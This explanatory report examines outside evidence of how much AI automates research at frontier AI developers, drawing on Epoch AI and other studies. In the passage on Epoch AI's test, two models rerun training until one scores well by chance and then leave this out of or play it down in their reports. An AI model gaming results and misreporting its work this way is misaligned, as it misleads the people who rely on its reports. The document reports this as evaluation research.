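Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's acceleration. Nobody credited them for OpenAI's, because agents in 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist therefore asks whether Anthropic simply got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. This is a serious alternative to METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. METR's guess may be better informed, because it drew on confidential evidence, but readers can't weigh most of that evidence.

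Chip prices offer less direct evidence. If algorithms improve much faster than the supply of chips grows, each chip becomes more useful and its price should rise. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks prices might be rising, but customers' demand for AI would raise them too. Overall, Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

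### Can a public model do the research itself?

Outsiders can also give a model a research problem and see whether it can solve it without people. In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, lets a model teach itself from its previous mistakes. The models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen it. Each had 3,000 hours on a powerful chip and no internet access, and had to come up with ideas, program them, run experiments and interpret the results.

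On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain over an existing baseline. But it also slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% after Epoch AI corrected for this. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Fable 5 and Sol both overstated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance, and their working notes indicated that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that relied on such reports to measure how much research its AI was doing could overstate automation without any person intending to. People would have to check every result, which would use up some of the time the AI had saved.

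Epoch AI chose a high standard, a human method that had worked well enough to publish. Most human attempts to invent such a method presumably fail, so the test shows that the models couldn't match a successful piece of research, not that they did worse than a typical researcher would have with the same chips.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, used a broader test. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personalities that language models adopt and one about detecting when data in a table have changed. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra money for chips. The papers' original authors then graded the agent's work as they would a submission to a leading conference.

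The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but abandoned them after small and badly designed experiments. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The agents' own AI reviewers kept finding serious faults, and the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

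Yet the agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. People gave only limited help, for example with passwords and a bug in the agent software. This surprised Kirgis and colleagues' collaborators, most of whom had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents showed no sign of misrepresenting their results.

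The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. But their criticisms largely matched the AI reviewers', and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways. So prejudice probably doesn't fully explain the result, although two projects are too few to establish a success rate.

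Both studies support the developers' claim that people are still needed for judgement, but they are weaker evidence about how much a developer depends on that judgement. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders don't know how much of frontier research needs original ideas and how much is steady improvement of a known score. If Anthropic is right that most progress is incremental, agents that fail both tests could still do most of the work that matters to the company.

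### Public models and internal ones

Tests of public models can also understate automation because developers may already be using better ones, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview. Testing and writing up the results adds further delay, and developers released two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, before Epoch AI had finished its report. Astra scored highest on the test, but apparently because it had memorised the human method during training. This is a common problem with public tests, since a newer model may be more capable but may also have seen the answer.

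Inside a company, agents also work with the company's own code and with staff who can correct them early. A test that forbids human help measures whether AI can replace researchers, but may miss how much AI helps them. Public models can also have restrictions that internal ones lack. For example, Fable 5 is restricted in helping to build large models, although this may not have affected a task as small as Epoch AI's.

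The results also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on METR's autumn tests of public models and warned that progress in these capabilities was becoming harder to track. A failed test in July is therefore poor evidence about what developers' internal models could do by December.

Finally, anyone can compare what a developer tells different audiences. In July OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. OpenAI may have thought the contribution too minor for a safety document, but it considered it worth advertising to customers.

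The table compares the main kinds of outside evidence as measures of how much research AI is doing.

| Sign | Likely direction of error | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|
| Research headcount | Understates automation while people are still needed for a few tasks | High, but affordable for a leading developer |
| Job advertisements | Either direction | Almost nothing |
| Researchers' pay | Understates automation if a few people earn most of the money | High |
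| Division of computing power | Either direction, depending on how efficient the agents are | Low if the company classifies its own use |
| Computing's share of research spending | Overstates automation while training runs keep growing | Low if the company can move costs between categories |
| Pretraining loss | Overstates AI's role if old human work arrives all at once; misses gains from reinforcement learning | Low while only the company can run the test |
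| Tests of public models on whole research projects | Understates automation if internal models are better | High if the company must withhold or weaken a product; lower if it can train for the test |
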